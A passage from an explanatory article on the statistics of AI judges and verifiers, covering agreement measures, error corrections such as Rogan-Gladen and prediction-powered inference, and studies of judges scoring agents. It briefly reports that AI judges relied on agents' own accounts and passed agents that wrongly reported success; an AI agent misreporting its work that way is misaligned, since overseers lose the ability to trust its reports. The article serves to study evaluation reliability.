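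A judge can pass either test because agreement among the human annotators is low. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, annotators chose among 16 possible relationships between two words, and pairs of annotators agreed only 33 per cent of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 38 per cent of items and passed. On a dataset that compares chatbot conversations, it matched the majority on 68 per cent of items but failed, despite a more generous margin, because the experts agreed with each other 66 per cent of the time.

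The margins are also debatable because they are widest for experts, whose labels cost the most. The standard is therefore loosest where good labels are likely to matter most. With a margin of 0.2, a judge that matches or beats the expert on 75 per cent of items can pass even if the expert matches or beats the judge on 90 per cent. Calderon and colleagues prove that when labels are categories, the ideal judge reproduces the majority vote, so a judge scores lower whenever it is right and the majority is wrong.

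Educational testers faced this problem before AI judges existed. In 2012 David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the Educational Testing Service proposed a framework for automated essay scoring that combines absolute and relative limits. Researchers usually cite these figures from it:

- Quadratic weighted kappa and the ordinary correlation with human scores should each be at least 0.70.
- Agreement between machine and human should be no more than 0.10 below agreement between two humans.
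- The machine's average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, and within 0.10 for each subgroup of test-takers.

The first limit is modest, since a correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of the variation in human scores. It would still stop a machine from qualifying merely because human markers disagree a lot. The limit on averages excludes a machine that ranks essays well but scores them all too high. None of these limits shows whether a pass/fail verifier makes the more harmful kind of mistake.

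### Equal agreement, unequal errors

Suppose a second human and a stricter verifier also check the 500 good and 500 bad outputs that the imaginary verifier checked.

| Grader | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs passed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary verifier | 50 | 150 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Second human | 100 | 100 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Stricter verifier | 150 | 50 | 80% | 0.60 |

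Both verifiers score exactly as well as a second human on either coefficient, but the hypothetical verifier would let three times as many bad outputs through a release gate as the stricter one.

Real judges differ in the same way. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 recorded attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people independently labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. The researchers also built a hard set of 284 attempts, mostly ones the labellers had disagreed on. The table gives percentages for two judges with nearly identical accuracy.

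| Judge and set | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all runs | 87.4 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all runs | 87.7 | 97.5 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5, hard runs | 58.1 | 43.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, hard runs | 59.2 | 90.7 | 45.5 |

On the hard runs, GPT-5 rejected more than half of the successes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted more than half of the failures. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 69.7 per cent of the hard runs correctly. A judge that rejected everything would have scored about the same, because 70 per cent of those runs are failures. Claude Opus 4.8 was far more useful, with sensitivity and specificity both about 70 per cent, but accuracy alone does not show this difference.

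Most of the 27 judges were too lenient. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and the most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task. The judges seem to have relied on the agent's own account of its work, so they were likely to pass an agent that wrongly reported success. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7 per cent of verdicts, while varying which screenshots the judges were given changed only 5 to 7 per cent.

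Matching a second human also means less when the verifier's mistakes are systematic. If several people label a dataset, their quirks partly cancel out, whereas a single automated judge applies the same quirk to every output. Adding more judges may not help. Sun and colleagues found that the top judges tended to fail on the same hard runs, so a majority vote of three improved on the best single judge by only about a percentage point.

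"As good as a second human" is a reasonable standard only if a team applies it to each kind of error separately. The verifier should pass no more bad outputs and reject no more good ones than the second human does, unless the team has decided to accept more errors of one kind in exchange for fewer of the other. The imaginary verifier does not meet this standard because it passes 50 more bad outputs than the second human in the table.

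### Where the disagreements fall

Agreement figures also average over grades, topics and types of task. In a Cambridge-led project, three AI models marked 761 psychology essays that students at three British universities had submitted for formal assessment. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compares the models' combined marks, out of 100, with the official human marks.

| University | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | Weighted kappa | Spearman's rho |
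|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

All three weighted kappas fall below the 0.70 minimum used in essay scoring. OpRaise describes the Cambridge figure as close to what two human markers would achieve, but that comparison uses typical agreement between markers rather than a second marking of the same essays. The average difference was the same at Cambridge and Nottingham, but weighted kappa was much lower at Nottingham. One possible reason is that weighted kappa depends on how widely the marks are spread, much as ordinary kappa depends on the base rate.

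The AI marks bunched towards the middle. An essay that a human gave 75 received several marks fewer from every model on average, and one given 50 received several marks more. ai@cam (2026), the Cambridge programme that funded the work, quotes the project's leader, Deborah Talmi, as warning that heavy reliance on such marking "underestimates brilliance". Some of this gap would probably appear with a second human marker too, because a mark of 75 is sometimes lucky and a fresh marker would tend to give less. The spread of the marks is stronger evidence of bunching, because a second human's marks should on average be about as spread out as the first's. On a scale where 1.0 means that the AI's marks are as spread out as the human ones, the models' results ranged from 0.47 to 0.82.

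The researchers told the models about the expected distribution of marks and warned them about the bias, but the bunching persisted. Combining the three models did not remove it either, because they all had the same tendency. The bunching does the most harm at the boundaries between a first and an upper second and between a pass and a fail.

A total mark can also hide disagreement about its parts. In a separate essay-marking study described in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026), AI and human markers gave fairly close overall marks on average, but their marks for individual criteria differed considerably.

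High agreement can coexist with a few serious errors. In *GANDR*, a paper on a system that drafts legal answers with citations, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to grade answers from 1 to 5. Two law-trained annotators graded 120 of the same answers without seeing the judge's grades. The judge's weighted kappa with them was 0.845, well above the 0.60 minimum the researchers had set in advance. The annotators' weighted kappa with each other was 0.979, so the judge would meet the absolute limit from essay scoring but fail the relative one.

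Qian and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the boundary between grades 4 and 5. The judge gave nine answers a 4, and both annotators gave all nine a 5. Treating 4 and 5 as the same grade raises exact agreement with the first annotator from about 78 to 86 per cent. This disagreement does not affect which answers pass, because the pass mark is 4.

The judge gave 49 answers a 5, and the published averages imply that the second annotator gave four of those a 1, the lowest grade. Under quadratic weights, these four disagreements count for 64, while the nine at the boundary count for 9. A team that changed only the wording of the boundary would improve exact agreement a good deal but leave the four wrong passes in place.

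The judge and the annotators also ranked the paper's six systems differently. In this sample of 20 answers per system, the annotators gave one system the highest average grade, while the judge gave it the second lowest. Twenty answers are too few to tell whether the judge is biased against that system, but the overall kappa of 0.845 does not show that the rankings differ.

How well a checker appears to agree with humans can depend heavily on the categories used. GANDR includes a second AI checker, which labels each claim in an answer as supported, partly supported, unsupported or wrongly cited. Its kappa with the annotators on these four labels was 0.275. When used only to flag claims that need attention, the checker had an F1 score of 0.84. But F1 doesn't count claims that both the checker and the annotators consider fine, and the published rates imply that the checker also flagged 19 of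 the 43 claims that the annotators considered fully supported.

For judges of computer-using agents, agreement depended more on the type of task than on the choice of judge. Sun and colleagues ran their judges on three older benchmarks and compared the verdicts with each benchmark's own hand-written checks. The best judges came close to 90 per cent agreement on phone tasks, came within about six points of that on web tasks, and fell well short of it on desktop tasks. The order was the same for every judge. These figures measure agreement between two kinds of automated verifier. The hand-written checks also contain errors, so the judges' true accuracy may be somewhat higher. The hard set, which has human labels, shows a similar pattern, with Windows the hardest platform and phones the easiest. A team whose product runs on Windows would learn little from a judge's average over all platforms.

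### A judge's agreement with itself

Running a judge twice on the same outputs measures its consistency, which people sometimes mistake for accuracy. OpRaise had each model mark 100 essays again over five days, using the setting that makes a model's answers vary least. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98 per cent and GPT-5.4 84 per cent. But combined, these models put only 35 per cent of the Manchester Metropolitan essays in the same degree class as the human markers had.

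Agreement between different models is weak evidence of accuracy too. Every pair of OpRaise's models had a weighted kappa above 0.74, higher than the kappa between the models' combined marks and human marks at any of the universities. Two models that both favour middling marks will agree with each other whether or not those marks are right.

Inconsistency does reveal errors. When Sun and colleagues reran the same judge on the same runs, with a setting that allows more variation, 6 to 9 per cent of its verdicts changed. Its overall accuracy barely moved, because changes in one direction offset changes in the other. These changes may be tolerable for a benchmark score, but in training each one matters. Taking the majority of repeated verdicts reduces this noise. It would not correct Claude Opus 4.6's essay marks, which hardly vary between repeated markings but are still too close to the middle.

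## Correcting a score for the verifier's errors

Repeating a verdict does not remove a consistent error, but a team that has measured the error can correct an average score for it. The correction does not identify which verdicts are wrong. If the imaginary verifier passed 600 of 1,000 outputs, the team can estimate that about 500 of the 1,000 are good, but not which of the 600 passes are mistakes. The corrected score is also uncertain because the measured error rates are uncertain.

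### Working back from the pass rate

The expected pass rate, as before, is (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × base rate + (1 − specificity). Solving this for the base rate gives the system's true rate of good outputs:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the imaginary verifier, with its pass rate of 0.6, this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The formula is called the Rogan-Gladen correction, after two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

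The hypothetical verifier scores weak systems too high and strong ones too low because its wrong passes and wrong rejections rarely cancel out. The table shows how many of each error it makes on 100 outputs from each of four systems.

| Good outputs | Bad outputs passed | Good outputs rejected | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 2 | 42 |
| 50 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 90 | 3 | 9 | 84 |

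A weak system produces many bad outputs that the verifier can wrongly pass and few good ones that it can wrongly reject, and a strong system does the reverse.

A score still needs correcting when the verifier's agreement with human labels is high. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a verifier with 80 per cent agreement can give a score up to 20 percentage points too high or too low. For example, if half the outputs are good, the score is 70 per cent when all the verifier's mistakes are wrong passes and 30 per cent when they are all wrong rejections. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example in which a real AI judge had "substantial" agreement with people, but statistical tests on its raw scores produced a false finding that looked very significant.

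### The margin of error

The estimate of 0.5 treats the verifier's sensitivity and specificity as known, but a team has to estimate them from a calibration set. Lee and colleagues give this formula for the variance of the corrected score:

variance = [P(1 − P)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

P is the pass rate on n judged outputs, T is the corrected true rate, and Se and Sp are the measured sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set has m₀ bad outputs and m₁ good ones. The first term covers the random variation in which outputs the team judged. The other two cover the uncertainty in specificity and in sensitivity.

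Suppose the verifier judges 1,000 outputs and passes 600, and a separate calibration set has 100 outputs of each kind. The three terms are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225, which add up to 0.00099. Dividing by J², or 0.36, gives a variance of 0.00275 and a standard error of 0.052. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the corrected score is 0.50, give or take 0.10. Judging an unlimited number of outputs would still leave a margin of 0.09, because three quarters of the variance comes from the calibration labels.

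This formula is unreliable for small calibration sets. For example, if the verifier makes no mistakes on the labelled bad outputs, the specificity term becomes zero, as though the verifier's specificity were known exactly. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary mistake to each group before calculating the interval, and make a similar adjustment to the pass rate. In the example, the adjusted interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.60.

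A simulation tested the method on a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity as the imaginary verifier, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration labels. The adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95 per cent of the time at every true rate tested. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

A team can narrow the interval somewhat by choosing how many labels to spend on each kind of output. Lee and colleagues' rule is:

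bad outputs / good outputs ≈ (1 / pass rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

In the example the ratio is 1.15, so 200 labels divide into 107 bad outputs and 93 good ones, which barely changes the margin. The rule matters more for weak systems. At a pass rate of 42 per cent, it assigns 141 labels to bad outputs and 59 to good ones, and the margin falls from 0.13 to 0.12. The rule requires rough estimates of the error rates, which Lee and colleagues get from a pilot of about ten labels of each kind.

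A team can't know which outputs are good until it labels them, so to get a particular mix of good and bad outputs, it must label more than it needs or reuse old labels. It should not choose outputs by the verifier's verdict, because a calibration set with extra passes overstates sensitivity and understates specificity.

### When human labels alone do better

Suppose the team ignores the judge and has people label a random sample of 200 outputs. If half are good, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 0.07. Combining the judge's 1,000 verdicts with 200 human labels gave a margin of 0.10, so using the judge made the estimate less precise.

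Most of the loss of precision comes from dividing by J. When J is 0.6, the division multiplies both the differences in pass rates and the random errors by 1.67. Before the division, the margin in the example is only 0.06. The correction also wastes information because it uses the human labels only to measure the verifier's mistakes and ignores what a random sample of labels shows directly about how many outputs are good.

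Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for the corrected score to beat an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. They assume unlimited judged outputs and equal sensitivity and specificity. Even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are good, both rates must be above about 0.85. By the same formula, both rates must be above about 0.93 when 90 per cent of outputs are good.

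The correction becomes very unstable when J is small. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured a J of 0.09 for one judge on one model's answers to biology questions, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies every error by about eleven, and the interval includes zero, where the formula is undefined. Fiedler also cites a 2003 result from epidemiology that a corrected estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one. This can happen near the crossover. At a true rate of 75 per cent, the imaginary verifier's raw score is right on average, with a margin of 0.03, and the correction widens that margin to 0.09. But a team needs labels to know whether it is near the crossover.

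These problems have occurred in published corrections. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two experimental conditions separately, with 48 calibration labels for each. The interval for their difference was −0.15 to 0.20, which the researchers considered too wide to support a headline result.

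A negative estimate means the pass rate is lower than the measured false positive rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge that looked for similar points in different reviews of the same paper had a specificity of 91/94, so it wrongly matched about 3.2 per cent of dissimilar pairs. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero when the raw rate was below that level. They calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers and redrawing the judge's error rates each time, because pairs from one paper are not independent and the simple variance formula assumes they are.

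### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids dividing by J. It needs a random sample of outputs with both a human label and a judge's verdict, and a larger set with verdicts only:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the larger set + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled sample

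Labels and verdicts count as 1 for good and 0 for bad. In the running example, a typical sample of 200 contains 100 good outputs, and the judge passes 120. The average difference, label minus verdict, is −0.1, so the estimate is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Its margin is 0.068, only slightly smaller than the 0.069 from the human labels alone.

The tuned form, known as PPI++, improves on this by deciding how much to rely on the judge. It starts from the average human label and uses the judge to detect whether the labelled sample was unusually good or bad:

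estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's pass rate on the larger set − judge's pass rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose people approve 53 per cent of the sample, and the judge passes 63 per cent of it but only 60 per cent of the larger set. The sample was probably a little better than average, so the human figure should come down. λ sets how much of the judge's 3-point difference to subtract. Its best value here is about 0.52, which lowers the estimate from 53 to 51.4 per cent. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 subtracts the full difference, as in ordinary PPI.

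The tuned form has a margin of 0.057 in the example. For large samples, it is equivalent to an average of the human-only estimate and the Rogan-Gladen estimate, weighted towards the more precise one. Here the human-only estimate gets 69 per cent of the weight. With a very poor judge, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would get almost no weight, so adding the judge should not make the result worse if there are enough labels to set λ well.

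Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that this ordering holds generally for pass/fail verdicts when the labelled outputs are a random sample and both sets are large. Tuned PPI is at least as precise as ordinary PPI, which is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. In their simulations, tuned PPI's intervals were typically 35 to 55 per cent narrower than ordinary PPI's. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

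They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two responses. They used a tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of models, as calibration labels. The 90 per cent intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for tuned PPI, 0.35 to 0.44 for ordinary PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. A win-rate interval 0.8 wide is practically useless. By the standard formula, the same 41 to 49 votes without a judge would give intervals roughly 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, therefore apparently did not improve precision, and tuned PPI mainly limited how much they widened the intervals.

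Other results from 2026 also indicate that the gain depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a share equal to the squared correlation between the verdicts and the labels. For the imaginary verifier, the squared correlation is 0.375, so with plenty of judged outputs, 125 human labels would suffice instead of 200. Arawjo considers a judge worth using from about 0.4 and too poor below 0.2, and the accompanying software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

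*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied tuned PPI to preferences on which the judge and people were only weakly correlated, and the improvement was marginal. A version that first identified the comparisons where the judge tended to match people did better at every sample size tested.

### Different assumptions about the labelled sample

PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction largely because it assumes more. It assumes that the average difference between human and verifier scores is the same in the labelled sample and the larger set. That difference depends on the share of outputs that are good, so both sets generally need to have the same base rate. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes only that the verifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

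Suppose a team labels 200 outputs from an easy set, of which 90 per cent are good, and uses them to correct the score of 0.6 on the main set. The correct score for the main set is still 0.50.

| Method | Margin with a random labelled sample | Estimate with the easy labelled set |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.069 | 0.90 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.103 | 0.50 |
| PPI | 0.068 | 0.66 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.057 | 0.82 |

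Tuned PPI does worse than ordinary PPI here because it relies more on the human average, which describes the wrong set. Rogan-Gladen is still right on average, but its margin grows to 0.18 because the easy set contains only 20 bad outputs. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When they varied the calibration set's base rate and kept the test set's at 0.5, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased.

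The lay summary of the conference version of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* is accordingly more cautious than the ordering above, calling the PPI approach more reliable "often, though not always". A team that can label a random sample of the outputs it is scoring should use tuned PPI. Rogan-Gladen is for teams that must rely on older or deliberately balanced labels, and it then needs a high J and error rates that do not change with the system being judged.

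### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail scores, tuned PPI cannot be beaten by any unbiased method that uses only a random labelled sample and the judge's verdicts on other outputs. With unlimited verdicts, tuned PPI makes each human label worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between human labels and the judge's verdicts. For the imaginary verifier, this is 1 / (1 − 0.375) = 1.6, so 200 labels are worth at most 320.

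Their main theorem applies when the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model it judges produces good outputs. Under that condition, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. Comparing the judge's accuracy with the model's makes most sense for tasks that are about as hard to judge as to perform, such as multiple-choice questions that the judge has to answer itself.

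If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, 10 of every 100 outputs are bad. A judge that agrees with the true labels 88 per cent of the time makes 12 mistakes in the same 100, more than the number of bad outputs it is supposed to count. The imaginary verifier has this rate of agreement when it judges such a model, and adding its verdicts to 200 labels makes them only as informative as about 264 labels alone.

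Agreement with human labels does not by itself guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. A judge that passes a random 90 per cent of this model's outputs agrees with the labels 82 per cent of the time and reports the right score on average, but it saves no labels because its verdicts are unrelated to whether the outputs are good.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses. With pass/fail verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of verdicts raised the factor slightly, but it stayed below two for the strongest models.

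The limit is looser for a judge that is better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum saving is a factor of four. Judges can save many more labels where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised verifier. The theorem also assumes a random sample. Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling from each might save somewhat more, but in the paper's experiments this rarely saved more than a factor of two for the strongest models. For a new model that may be better than any available judge, a team should expect to need at least about half as many human labels as it would without a judge.

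### What zero errors can rule out

Sometimes a verifier makes no errors on its calibration set. If it rejects all 100 bad outputs in the set, its measured specificity is 1, but a verifier that wrongly passes 2 per cent of bad outputs would still have a 13 per cent chance of rejecting all 100.

If the true error rate is q, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/n. If a verifier passes none of 100 bad outputs, the upper bound on its false positive rate is therefore about 3 per cent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the 3/n rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without complications.

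*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a model that produces no harmful response to any of them could still have a harmful-response rate of almost 0.6 per cent on prompts of that kind. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses.

A clean result is less informative when the harm is rarer. Kaur compares a model with a given harm rate to one with half that rate. When the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. When they are 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

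The bound holds only if the cases are independent and represent the ones people care about. Five hundred rewordings of one prompt provide much less evidence than 500 separate prompts. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, reviewers checked 25 apparent false alarms and found none that clearly were. This would suggest an upper bound of about 12 per cent, but the bound does not apply to the judge's flags in general because the researchers chose those cases to learn why the judge flagged them.

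It also requires knowing n, the number of independent cases. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined near-zero results that AI developers had published. One was based on repeated attempts at a single task, and another on a count of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither the number of attempts nor the number of tasks can simply be used as n. A reported 0 per cent may also not mean zero errors, since 4 errors in 1,000 round to 0 per cent.

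Finally, when a judge flags no failures, that result cannot limit the true failure rate without human labels, because a judge that never flags anything would produce the same result. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, reaches this conclusion about a batch in which its judge flagged nothing. If labels showed that the judge catches one failure in five, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 15/n instead of 3/n. The study's own figure of one in five is the share of failure patterns that the judge caught, so it can't supply that bound for individual turns of a conversation.

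## When error rates differ between the systems being judged

Teams often use scores to decide whether a new version of a system is better than the old one, and often they have labels only for the old version's outputs. They can reuse those labels in the Rogan-Gladen correction if the verifier makes mistakes at the same rates on both versions. If the rates differ, the correction can make the comparison much less accurate.

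A verifier's error is differential when its rate depends on which system produced the output. If the error rates are the same for both systems, they only shrink the measured difference, as when a 10-point gain is measured as 6 points with the imaginary verifier. Differential error can also create an apparent gain, hide a real one, or make a loss look like a gain.

### A gain that does not exist

Suppose the old and new systems both produce good outputs half the time. The imaginary verifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 on both, but its false positive rate is 0.3 on the old system and 0.4 on the new one, perhaps because the new system's bad outputs are better written. It passes 60 per cent of the old outputs and 65 per cent of the new ones, so the new system appears 5 points better even though the two are equally good.

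The team then corrects both scores with the error rates it measured on the old system. The old score becomes (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.50, which is right. The new score becomes (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.583, so the false gain grows from 5 points to 8.3. The new system's own error rates would have given (0.65 − 0.40) / 0.5 = 0.50.

To see why the gain grows, split the reported change into two parts:

reported change = J × true change + D

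D = change in sensitivity × new share of good outputs + change in false positive rate × new share of bad outputs

J is the verifier's Youden index on the old system, and D is the differential part. The reported change is J times the true change, plus D. Correcting both scores with the old error rates divides this whole sum by J, which recovers the true change but also enlarges D to D / J. In the example, D is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the correction enlarges it to 0.05 / 0.6 = 0.083.

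The next table keeps the same error rates and varies how good the new system really is. The changes are in percentage points.

| Good outputs from new system | True change | Reported change | After correction with old rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −5 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| 50% | 0 | +5 | +8.3 |
| 60% | +10 | +10 | +16.7 |
| 70% | +20 | +15 | +25 |
| 80% | +30 | +20 | +33.3 |

At a true gain of 10 points, the shrinkage and the differential part cancel, so the raw comparison is exactly right. The correction removes only the shrinkage, which leaves the differential part and makes the corrected comparison wrong. For gains, the old calibration is more accurate than the raw scores only when the true gain is above 20 points, and successive versions of a system usually differ by less than that.

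### Thirty-five coding agents

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how much this matters for real upgrades. The study used 35 entries from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, all running on mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a language model work on code. Most of the entries differed in which model they used. For each of 250 issues, three AI judges read the issue and each agent's repair and decided, without running any code, whether the repair resolved the issue. The reference labels came from the projects' own tests. The main results exclude a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, because it became unavailable partway through.

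The error rates in the table are medians across the agents, in per cent. The last two columns give the average size, in points, of the error when a judge compared successive versions.

| Judge | False positive rate | Range across agents | Good repairs rejected | Error, raw scores | Error, old calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7 | 7.5 to 95.0 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0 | 9.5 to 90.0 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 21.8 |
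| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0 | 2.0 to 69.0 | 22.2 | 5.1 | 16.5 |

The false positive rate varied widely between agents. Agents fail on different issues, which could explain some of the variation, so Li also compared failed repairs of the same issue. The false positive rate was still 21 to 26 points higher, depending on the judge, for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and this adjusted false positive rate averaged 0.82. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' good repairs, but this difference was smaller, so J was lower for stronger agents.

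Li had recorded this prediction before reading the verdicts. A follow-up on eight configurations of OpenHands, another coding agent, found a stronger correlation of 0.94. This shows that the pattern isn't limited to mini-SWE-agent, but the follow-up used the same 250 issues, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for other tasks.

Nobody yet knows why stronger agents' failures are more convincing. Judges accepted far fewer failures on issues that many other agents had solved, whereas Li expected them to accept more if near misses were the cause. Persuasive summaries can't be the cause either, because the judges saw only the repair. Adding the agent's final message in a randomised experiment changed false acceptance by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which is within the noise.

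Li studied upgrades using 20 pairs of successive versions chosen in advance, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Three judges scored each pair, which gave 60 comparisons. The change in the judges' raw scores differed from the change in test results by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates increased the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

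The raw error was fairly small because shrinkage and differential error partly cancelled, as they do in the 60 per cent row of the earlier table. Differential error averaged 6.8 points in favour of the newer version. The judges' median J on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38, so dividing by J made the differential error roughly three to five times as large. In 35 per cent of the comparisons, the corrected score fell outside 0 to 100 per cent before Li clipped it to that range.

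Some of the added error would have occurred without differential error, because dividing by a small J also enlarges random errors. With simulated judges whose error rates did not depend on the agent, old calibration multiplied the average error by about 1.5 to 1.7, whereas the actual factor was 5.2. The size of the increase also depends on the judge. On the repairs that Claude Opus 5.5 managed to judge, old calibration raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

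### What it means for release decisions

The effect on release decisions was milder. The judges' scores and the tests led to different conclusions in 11 of the 60 comparisons (18 per cent). The simulated judges without differential error disagreed with the tests more often, in about 33 per cent. No real judge confidently preferred a version that the tests showed to be worse.

The judges' bias towards stronger agents probably explains this. When an upgrade is a real improvement, the bias works in the same direction and offsets some of the shrinkage, but it also makes the judges overconfident. In eight of the 11 disagreements, a judge found a clear improvement where the tests were inconclusive. In the other three, it missed one that the tests found. Some of the eight improvements may be real, since test results rose in six of them, but others look doubtful. For a change from Claude Sonnet 4.5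 to a high-effort configuration with newer agent software, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, while two judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6.

The tests reject some correct repairs, for instance by requiring details that the issue never mentions, and a judge that accepts such a repair is counted as wrong. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample with the maintainers' own repair in view. It disagreed with the tests on 41 of 175 repairs that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted. The actual false positive rates may therefore be lower than those in the table. But GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests about equally often for strong and weak agents, so faulty tests do not seem to explain why the false positive rate rises with agent ability.

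GPT-5.5 may share the judges' weaknesses, so its review isn't conclusive. Li has prepared 489 repairs for two human reviewers, but neither had labelled any when the paper appeared. Until they do, the results show how the judges differ from the tests, and only indirectly how often the judges are wrong. The raw verdicts aren't public, so other researchers cannot easily check the analysis.

### Web agents, customer service and exam questions

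The prediction about stronger agents came from AgentRewardBench, a public set of expert-labelled attempts by AI agents at website tasks. Li analysed 1,106 attempts by four agents, each judged by 15 automatic evaluators. Every evaluator accepted failures from the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks (by 5.0 points on average), and failures from the weakest, Llama 3.3, less often (by 6.7 points). With only four agents, the link to ability could easily be chance, and only five of the 14 AI judges showed a statistically clear difference in error rates between agents. Calibrating from one agent raised the average error in comparisons from 4.3 to 6.7 points, a much smaller increase than for the coding agents.

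Another analysis of the same collection seems to favour reusing calibration. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, calibrated two evaluators on three of the agents and used the result to predict the expert labels for the fourth. The predictions were better than the raw verdicts for all eight pairings of evaluator and agent.

But this doesn't show that old calibration is safe for comparing agents. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. Raw verdicts are always 0 or 1, so turning them into moderate probabilities usually improves the score, even if the probabilities are a few points too high for one agent. An error that small can still decide a comparison. In Huang's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about one point ahead of GPT-4o by the experts' labels, but GPT-4o came first by the labels from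 GPT-4o-mini, one of the evaluators.

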